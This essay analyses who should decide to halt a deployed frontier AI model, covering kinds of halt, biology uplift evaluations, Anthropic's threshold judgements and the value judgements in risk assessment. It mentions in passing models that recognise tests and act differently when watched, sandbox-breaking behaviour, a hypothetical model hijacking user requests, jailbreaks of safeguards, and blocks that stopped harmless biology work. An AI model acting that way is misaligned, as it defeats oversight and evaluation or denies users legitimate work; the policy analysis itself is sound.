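# Who should decide to halt a deployed frontier AI model, and on what evidence

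## What it means to halt a deployed AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software or operating other programs. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. A halt is any decision that stops some or all use of such a model once people are using it. It may last an hour or be permanent, and it may affect one customer or everyone.

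### How frontier models reach users

A model's learning is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so how hard it is to halt depends largely on who has copies.

Most people use a model only through a product built around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, an app that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API) instead, which lets their own software send requests to a model that someone else hosts. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, may run on another company's model. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, and people run these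 "open-weight" models on their own machines, alter them and pass them on. Developers also use models internally, sometimes ones that the public never sees.

The usual reason for considering a halt is a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Developers and outside testers look for dangerous capabilities with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires a specified response. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collects examples of these thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

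The required response is usually a safeguard, meaning a measure that keeps a capability from being misused or causing harm, such as a request filter or an identity check. A model that crosses a threshold is therefore not automatically taken off the market. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The case for a halt arises when a model's safeguards no longer match its capabilities, because the capabilities prove greater or the safeguards weaker than the developer believed.

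### The kinds of halt

In practice, a developer that controls access to its model has many options between leaving it fully on and shutting it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which draws on incident response in cybersecurity, lists twenty measures in five groups. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law provides for stopping dangerous technologies, Perez (2026) objects that the term "kill switch", which lawmakers and journalists often use, makes stopping look like one mechanical act with two positions, on and off.

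| Kind of halt | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Restricting users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Limiting frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| Restricting abilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in at once, or stop customers from retraining it |
| Restricting uses | Bar high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser |
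| Shutting down | Take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, or destroy it |

Developers can combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that political opponents of a small country's government use software agents, built on a company's model, to destabilise it. The company limits prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further controls.

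Halts also differ in their intended length. A suspension is meant to be temporary, while a withdrawal has no planned return to service. A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version, which helps only if that version lacks the fault. The people who order a halt may not know which kind it will turn out to be, since they may not know whether the model can be repaired.

A narrow halt does less damage than a broad one, but it requires the developer to distinguish between different users and different uses. This is fairly easy with paying customers and much harder with people who reach the model through another company's product. If the developer cannot make the distinction, a narrow order has broad effects. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that a US directive of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from two models,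 but the company disabled both for every customer.

### Halting, not releasing and pausing training

Public debate often confuses halting a deployed model with deciding not to release one or pausing training. Perez recounts examples close to all three from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's shutoff of access to the two models was a halt because they were already in use. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so nobody lost a service they already had. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies called for an international capacity to slow the development of automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed coordinated checkpoints on capabilities, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed the idea the same day.

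Those last proposals concern models that do not exist yet. Perez observes that they leave open how anyone would stop a system already in operation. A complete pause in training would keep every model now on sale available, and halting a deployed model need not delay the next training run.

The decisions also address different dangers. Pausing training makes sense when a developer cannot protect the weights of a more capable model from theft, or when the model itself is becoming dangerous as it learns. Withholding a release keeps a dangerous ability from the public. A halt addresses harm that current use is causing or could cause. Developers' safety frameworks reflect some of these differences. Meta's, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls for not releasing a model if its risk is "high" and stopping its development if the risk is "critical".

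A company may withhold a model from the public while its own staff and software agents use it every day. Stopping that internal use counts as halting a deployed model, even though no customer would notice.

### Why a running service is harder to stop

People build products and services on a model once it is deployed. According to Bengio and colleagues, a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread through all of them. A shutdown can also affect all of them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it could break customers' products and, in certain industries, cause deaths or serious economic harm. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down its model Galactica after three days because of false statements, but neither had been available long enough for much to depend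 on it. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to grow less willing to pull a model as more customers rely on it. They recommend that developers and customers agree beforehand on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

Halting a model can itself be dangerous. Perez compares it to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators stop the process in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the release they want to prevent. A halt can still be right when a model has many users, because wide use makes stopping more disruptive but also increases the harm a dangerous model can do if it keeps running.

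Evidence of danger may also appear only after release. Earlier tests can miss an ability, and people can later extend what a model can do by connecting it to new tools or building it into agents that work through long tasks. Such additions can make a once-sound release decision unsound without any change to the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has also become less dependable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If a user has already obtained the design of a pathogen and shared it, a late halt can prevent further cases but cannot undo that one.

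A full halt is impossible once a model's weights can be downloaded. Websites that host the files can remove them, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined people can keep their own copies or find others. Those people can also remove the safeguards, and no one can force them to install a correction. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore includes testing for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before a developer releases the weights. For these models, the release decision is the last chance to keep the model out of use entirely. Theft creates much the same problem for a closed model, because the developer can shut down its own service but not the thief's copy.

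### Three jobs in every halt

Any halt involves three jobs: establishing the facts, deciding, and carrying out the decision. An evaluator, the person or body that tests the model, establishes the facts and reports a finding, which is an account of what the evidence shows and how sure the evaluator is, without a recommendation to halt. Whoever decides must weigh the finding against the losses a halt would cause and who would bear them. The decider also needs halting authority, the power to order a halt that others must carry out. Carrying it out means cutting access everywhere the model runs, checking that the cut has worked, and helping customers switch to something else.

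These jobs require different skills and powers, and today they are often done by different people or organizations with no link between them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that both build systems and make the decisions about them, and independent evaluators who can examine systems and give warnings but cannot stop anything. It also distinguishes technical control, meaning that someone can stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop.

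Some evidence suggests that the means to stop a system and the authority to use it can be missing separately. Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores usually had somebody with a practical means to intervene but no clear authority to do so, while cases involving vehicles and robots mostly lacked the means. Many of these cases are very different from halting a frontier model, so the percentages do not apply to it, but the distinction between means and authority does.

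To see what the division of labour changes, suppose a company's model serves two million people and helps several cities sort emergency calls. A user reports that the model, when used with a freely available add-on, can break into a waterworks' control software.

In one version, the company's head of safety does all three jobs. She repeats the attack and finds that it works in six of twenty attempts. She could block the add-on within the hour, but the company is about to sign a large contract that depends on it, and she leaves the model unchanged. Nobody outside the company can tell whether she doubted the evidence or wanted to protect the contract, and she may not be sure herself.

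In another version, a testing institute repeats the attack, reports the six successes, and explains why it thinks a skilled attacker would do better. A public authority weighs that finding against the needs of the emergency services and orders the company to block the add-on for everyone except the cities' call centres. The company's engineers carry out the order. This takes four days, during which the waterworks remains exposed. In return, people know to go to the institute if they dispute the number of successes, to the authority if they dispute the balance it struck, and to the company if the block does not hold.

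Four days will sometimes be too long. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model begins to hijack its users' requests in the middle of the night. An automatic limit cuts off most users because too many of them marked the answers as unsatisfactory, and the leader of the security team then shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. People still make the decision behind an automatic limit, but they make it earlier, when they choose the trigger, which is the evidence or event that permits or requires a halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move by an amount set in calmer times.

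Medicine is a useful comparison because doctors and researchers have long had to decide when to stop a patient's treatment or a clinical trial. A doctor may know better than anyone what a treatment can achieve, but that knowledge does not settle whether the result would be worth having. Researchers have also divided the work of stopping a trial among several bodies. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Covid-19 vaccine trials that paused when a participant fell ill. An independent board investigated and made a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. The comparison is limited because stopping treatment centres on one patient, whereas halting a model can affect millions of users, and the people it endangers may never have used it.

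## What a capability evaluation can establish

A capability evaluation investigates a feared harm and produces a finding about one model. Evaluators decide whose misuse to worry about, which tasks to set, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and what to compare the model with. Each choice limits what the result can mean. Most of the examples here come from biology, where evaluators have used methods ranging from multiple-choice questions to an eight-week laboratory trial.

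### From a feared harm to a finding

Evaluators first write a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and what they would need from the AI, because a claim like "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the safety report released with the model, uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon with the model's help. In the second, a well-funded team develops a new kind of weapon, and the model replaces one of the few world-class specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic sets a lower threshold for the first danger (CB-1) and a higher one for the second (CB-2). The two need different tests because people with basic training want dependable instructions for known steps, while a well-funded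 team wants ideas and judgement that it cannot hire.

Evaluators can't safely test the harm itself, so they set tasks that stand in for parts of it. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 questions about virology images, had it plan how to obtain a pathogen, and had it design DNA fragments that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It also asked the model to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble properly. Anthropic calls success at this last task a "necessary but insufficient" sign of skill with new viral designs. A model that fails it probably lacks something the threat requires, but passing doesn't show that a model has the other skills needed. The DNA task is a poor stand-in, and Anthropic plans to retire it, because its scoring can pass a design that would never produce a working virus and fail one that might.

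Evaluators next have to draw out the best performance a model can give, which is called elicitation. A model may score badly because it refuses, lacks a suitable tool or runs out of time, and a determined attacker might get round all of these. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on a version without safeguards and gave it web search and research tools. Seven of the twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include some intention to elicit a model's full abilities, but people can disagree about how much effort is enough. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, examined a task in which Anthropic compared the model's RNA designs with those of 57 people. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a text allowance worth about $50. The reviewers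 estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the score may understate what a well-funded user could get from the model.

Evaluators then need a comparison, usually with people who lack the model. Uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can do, and it depends on the baseline. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's policy uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Someone considering a halt would also want to know what people could still do with rival models.

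Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on virology image questions, while experts averaged 0.22. This comparison measures only how well the model answers questions. A person who can get good answers from it may still fail at the laboratory work.

Finally, the evaluators state the result and how sure they are of it. They should report how many attempts they made, how much the scores varied and what they left untested, because a pass mark alone can mislead. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one pathogen-planning task, just above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set for notable ability, but a score of 0.79 would have indicated almost the same danger.

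### Present, absent or not ruled out

An evaluation can support one of three conclusions: the model has an ability, the model lacks it, or the evaluators cannot rule it out. To show that the model has the ability, evaluators need a convincing demonstration under stated conditions. Showing that the model lacks it is harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right prompt or tool. The evidence that it lacks the ability is strongest when the model fails badly at something the threat requires and keeps failing with better tools and more time.

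Evaluators often cannot rule out an ability, partly because models now pass the easier tests. When a model failed at basic virology, evaluators could simply argue that it could not guide a novice through building a weapon. Passing does not prove that a model can do this, and proof would require someone to build a weapon. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses its lower threshold, and it treats its recent models as if they had. Thresholds are also hard to apply when they use phrases such as "significantly help" without specifying how much help is too much.

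A numerical threshold can leave the same doubt. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's own AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up that research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.62 to 2.28. The best estimate is below the threshold but the interval extends above it, so Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold. The estimate was for a later internal model, not the one Anthropic was releasing. The day after the release, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

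"Cannot rule out" can describe anything from a faint suspicion that a model has an ability to near certainty that it does. Evaluators who use the phrase should therefore also state how likely they think it is that the model has the ability and what evidence would change their minds.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift directly. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory. The participants used a harmless virus in five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters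 off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group completed all three, as did four in the group with models.

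| Measure | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

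On the main measure, the researchers found no significant difference (P = 0.759). Chance could easily have produced this result if the models had no effect, but the result does not show that they had none. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without a model, the confidence interval allows a success rate of about 1.6 to 17 per cent with one. The nine successes are therefore compatible with models that hinder novices and with models that raise the share who complete the whole sequence to more than one in six. Anyone deciding whether a model is dangerous has to consider the upper end of that range.

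The trial was too small for such difficult work. Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group to finish. At the completion rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

The other results suggest the models helped a little. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The estimate for a typical task gives an 86 per cent probability that the models help at all, but they are unlikely to help by a factor of more than 2.6. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

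These figures apply to beginners using mid-2025 models. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and 40 per cent of participants with model access never uploaded an image for advice. Newer models or more practised users might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial was also easier than real life in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

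Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models had about four times the odds of a correct answer that novices without them had (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5 to over 17 per cent. Practical skill may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource.

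Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge (know-how gained through practice) as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who performed complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The trial partly supports their argument, because more novices than expected learned to grow cells. But far fewer than expected assembled DNA or produced the virus, so practical difficulty still stopped most people at some point.

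### Anthropic's judgement of Claude Mythos 5.2

To apply its higher threshold, Anthropic has to judge whether a model could substitute for a rare expert, and it relies largely on people's opinions of the model's work. By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not cross the threshold, but it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

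Five months later the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence, which comes from exercises in which teams had 16 hours to work on scientific problems with the model. One exercise involved bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 days for results produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10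 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so better software might improve the results without any change to the model.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but asks what score would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and each time the company judges that the improvement is not enough. Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and doubts these tests would give warning beforehand. This objection does not overturn the November judgement, but it means outsiders cannot predict the next one or check it against a fixed standard. Anthropic could reply that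 a fixed score would be worse if the test behind it were a poor stand-in for the threat, as its own DNA task was. It could still say in advance what kind of result would change its mind.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes an updated definition of the threshold. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only a model that substitutes for scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help make a novel weapon.

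Expert opinion is weak evidence when it comes from only a few experts. The LessWrong review of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them on chemical weapons. Two of the three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero on a scale up to four. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

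Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos 5 and 5.1 for dual-use biology research, although it judged that neither model crossed the higher threshold. A developer can reasonably act when it is unsure whether a model crosses a threshold, but it needs a reason beyond the test result to decide how far to go.

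### Evidence that appears after release

Testers can show that a model would help an attacker, but only misuse reports, which don't exist until people use the model, can show that anyone is trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five of Anthropic's case studies involved biological research with possible uses in weapons, and that the company banned accounts in response.

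These cases cannot show how common misuse is, because Anthropic said it chose the most notable and novel activity, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, and it can report only what it noticed. Intent is also often unclear. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated users can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

A demonstrated bypass, often called a jailbreak, is evidence about a safeguard rather than about the model's abilities. It matters most when the developer already accepts that the model may have a dangerous ability, because the case for keeping the model in service then depends on the safeguard. One working bypass disproves a claim that the safeguard cannot be bypassed. To judge the danger, evaluators must also find out how easily other people can repeat the bypass and how much dangerous help the model then gives.

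Incidents can expose failures that no one thought to test for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Evaluators could have measured the filters' accuracy perfectly and still missed this, because the problem was which conversations Anthropic ran them on.

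Evidence from real use comes late, however, and a lack of reported misuse is only weak reassurance, because people may not have tried to misuse the model or their misuse may have gone unnoticed. If people run the model on their own machines, the developer may have no way to detect misuse.

### What a finding leaves out

Even an excellent evaluation does not give the probability of real harm. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If ten people try in a year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.02, but if a thousand try, it rises from one to two. An evaluation can at best estimate how much the model improves each person's chance. Someone else must estimate how many people will try, how likely they are to get materials and avoid arrest, and how much damage a success would do.

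A capability score also does not measure what people would lose in a halt. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each working with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of the plant-disease specialists from those of the general microbiologists. If the model can replace scarce experts, it could help an attacker, but it could also help a country that has few plant pathologists. Restricting a model also causes losses. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut those blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too much harmless work.

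Test results also cannot settle who should bear the danger or the losses, or how much risk is acceptable. Developers' policies offer little guidance on the last point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them, and none reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would accept. How sure a decision-maker should be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which evaluators cannot work out from the model's performance.

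They can still give the decider a precise account of what they know. In the earlier example of the waterworks, the testing institute might report:

The institute tested the current model, with its safeguards on and the public add-on installed, against a copy of the waterworks' control software. The model broke in on 6 of 20 attempts (30 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 54 per cent). Three professional security testers each spent two days trying without the model, and all failed. The model can therefore carry out the attack, and a skilled attacker using it would very likely succeed more often than the institute did. The institute did not test other utilities' software, so it cannot rule out that the attack works there. It does not know how many people have tried the attack, and it has not assessed how much blocking the add-on would harm users.

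## Where value judgements enter the decision to halt

In the waterworks example, the testing institute reports how often the attack succeeds and a public authority decides what to do. This division of labour works only if the institute can establish the facts without judging how much the danger and the disruption matter. American regulators of toxic chemicals debated such a division in the 1980s, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about how far it is possible.

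### Separating the assessment of a risk from the response

The best-known argument for the division is in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee studied how government agencies handled chemicals that might cause cancer. It distinguished risk assessment, which describes what a hazard could do to people's health, from risk management, which weighs those effects against the other consequences of regulating. The committee recommended that agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two.

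Its main reason was trust. If people think the cost of a ban influenced how an agency read the evidence, they will doubt the reading, and the ban may lose legitimacy. Suspicion alone can have this effect. A developer that tests its own model has the same problem, as the head of safety did when she left the model unchanged while a large contract was pending.

However, the committee did not recommend separate organisations. It surveyed the agencies and found no clear evidence that those with more separation were better at keeping political and economic pressure out of their assessments. Separation also impedes necessary communication, since assessors need to know which responses are under consideration and deciders need to hear directly from assessors how weak the evidence is. The committee therefore opposed proposals, including a bill in Congress, to move risk assessment out of the regulatory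 agencies altogether.

The National Academies' committee proposed that, before deciding, an agency write an assessment that distinguished its scientific grounds from its policy grounds, and that a panel of independent scientists review it. The review would come before the agency announced a plan, because agencies listen less to criticism once they have committed themselves. The committee did not want the panel's view to bind the agency, which had to remain responsible for its own actions. In an emergency, the agency could act first and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards.

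Most of this would suit a halting authority. The emergency exception would apply when a model is already helping an attacker. The committee also wanted written assessments for important decisions not to regulate. Such assessments may matter even more for AI, because a developer can leave a model running without announcing a decision.

The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), written by a later committee of the same council, kept the distinction but warned against applying it too strictly. It agreed that the distinction helps to shield scientists from political pressure and to keep the size of a risk separate from the cost of dealing with it. But experts who work alone may produce a sound answer to the wrong question. In East Liverpool, Ohio, a series of studies failed to persuade many local people to accept a hazardous waste incinerator, and test burns meant to reduce the uncertainty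 increased the controversy. Some residents feared that by the time the tests were over, so much money would have been spent on the plant that the government could no longer refuse it. A better estimate of the emissions could not answer that objection. An AI model that stays in service while evaluators finish their work can likewise become harder to halt, because customers keep building products around it.

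The 1996 committee proposed involving the people affected from the start, when experts are choosing what to study. In the waterworks case, the emergency call centres might ask the institute to test the proposed block as well as the attack, so that the authority would know how much of the centres' work the block would interrupt. The committee thought standard procedures, rather than long consultations, often suited repeated decisions, while new or controversial ones might need their own process.

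It also insisted that science alone can never settle a decision about risk. For example, no analysis can show whether a 30 per cent lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15 per cent risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, so the choice depends on what people think is fair.

### How the cost of a mistake enters a finding

Neither committee believed that the assessment itself could be entirely free of value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner had explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, he argued, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic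 ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

Statistical tests involve the same choice. A researcher who uses the common 5 per cent significance level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect where none exists. Rudner pointed out that the level is a convention with no rigid theoretical justification. For a given experiment, a stricter level leads to fewer false alarms but more missed effects.

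Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that it arises well before scientists reach a conclusion, because they can also make mistakes in choosing methods, classifying data and interpreting results. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. Regulators relied heavily on its slides of liver tissue from female rats. Pathologists examined the slides for the original study, again for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and again for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in the 1990 review could not readily agree and resorted to majority voting.

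A pathologist classifying doubtful growths risks imposing needless costs on industry by counting them all as cancer, or leaving the public exposed by counting them all as harmless. Researchers often prevent bias by hiding which animals received the chemical, but here the pathologists could tell because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 review.

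Scientists also had to judge how to interpret the counts. The lowest dose produced no significant increase in tumours, and some scientists concluded that dioxins are harmless below a certain level. But each group contained only about 50 rats, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

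AI evaluators make similar choices. Suppose that in three of the institute's 14 failed attacks on the waterworks, the model obtained a working password but ran out of time before using it. Counting those attempts as successes would raise the success rate from 30 to 45 per cent. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference but was too small to rule out a substantial one. Anyone who treats that result as proof of safety has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. The National Academies' 1996 committee observed that assuming no effect until the data show one places the heavier burden of proof on those who want to restrict an activity.

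For Douglas, the seriousness of a mistake can affect how much evidence scientists should demand, but it is not evidence that a hypothesis is true or false. An evaluator can reasonably repeat a test because missing a danger would be disastrous, but not record a model's clear success at a dangerous task as a failure because a halt would be expensive.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued against Rudner that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to act on it. Jeffrey imagined a scientist testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. If the scientist declares the batch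 safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against the consequences of their own decision.

A company that uses a model to suggest recipes and a city that uses it to sort emergency calls can rely on the same probability of a fault and still make different decisions. This is a strong argument for reporting findings without recommending a halt.

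Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks present laws without giving their probabilities.

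Douglas's rat example raises a more practical problem. The pathologists had to classify the doubtful slides before anyone could calculate a probability, and a regulator who saw only the final figure could not tell how they had classified them. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. It argues that they must make value judgements for practical reasons, in part because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An AI evaluator who has to choose between "unlikely" and "cannot rule out" is in this position, since the wording may determine whether anyone acts.

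Jeffrey's approach still removes the largest value judgement from the evaluator's work, because someone who reports a probability does not have to say how much risk is too much. Evaluators can also disclose many of the smaller judgements. The testing institute could report both 30 and 45 per cent and describe the three doubtful attempts. How those attempts are classified matters only if the authority would decide differently at the two figures, and in that case the authority can see that its decision depends on that judgement and make it itself. No institute can report every choice in a long evaluation this way, so it has to pick out those most likely to change the decision. This requires knowing roughly what the authority is considering, which is one reason the 1983 committee did not want to isolate assessors from deciders.

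### How likely must harm be to justify a halt?

A decider needs to value the possible outcomes as well as estimate their probabilities. Jeffrey used a standard rule for rational choice, in which the decider multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the higher total. In a choice between two actions, only the differences between their outcomes matter.

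For a halt, let *p* be the probability that continued deployment causes serious harm. Let *L* be the loss from continuing when it does, meaning how much worse things turn out than if the model had been halted. Let *C* be the cost of halting when continued deployment would have caused no serious harm. The expected loss from continuing is then *p* × *L*, and the expected loss from halting is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Halting is better when

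*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the rule is to halt when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose two officials agree that the probability of serious harm is 5 per cent. One thinks the harm would be nine times as bad as a needless halt, and the other thinks it would be ninety-nine times as bad.

| Official's view | Halt if *p* exceeds | Expected loss from continuing | Expected loss from halting | Decision at 5% |
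|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 9*C* | 10% | 0.45*C* | 0.95*C* | Continue |
| *L* = 99*C* | 1% | 4.95*C* | 0.95*C* | Halt |

More testing would resolve their disagreement only if it moved the probability of serious harm above 10 per cent or below 1 per cent. The second official also has to accept that 19 of every 20 such halts will interrupt a model that would have done no serious harm, so a halt that turns out to have been unnecessary does not prove that the decision was bad.

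The first official might still agree to a suspension. Suppose suspending the model for two weeks costs a tenth as much as withdrawing it and lets evaluators find out whether the danger is real. If it is not, the developer restores the service, and the only cost is that of the suspension. With *L* still nine times the original *C*, the threshold falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 / (0.1 + 9), or about 1.1 per cent. At a probability of 5 per cent, the official should suspend the model but not withdraw it.

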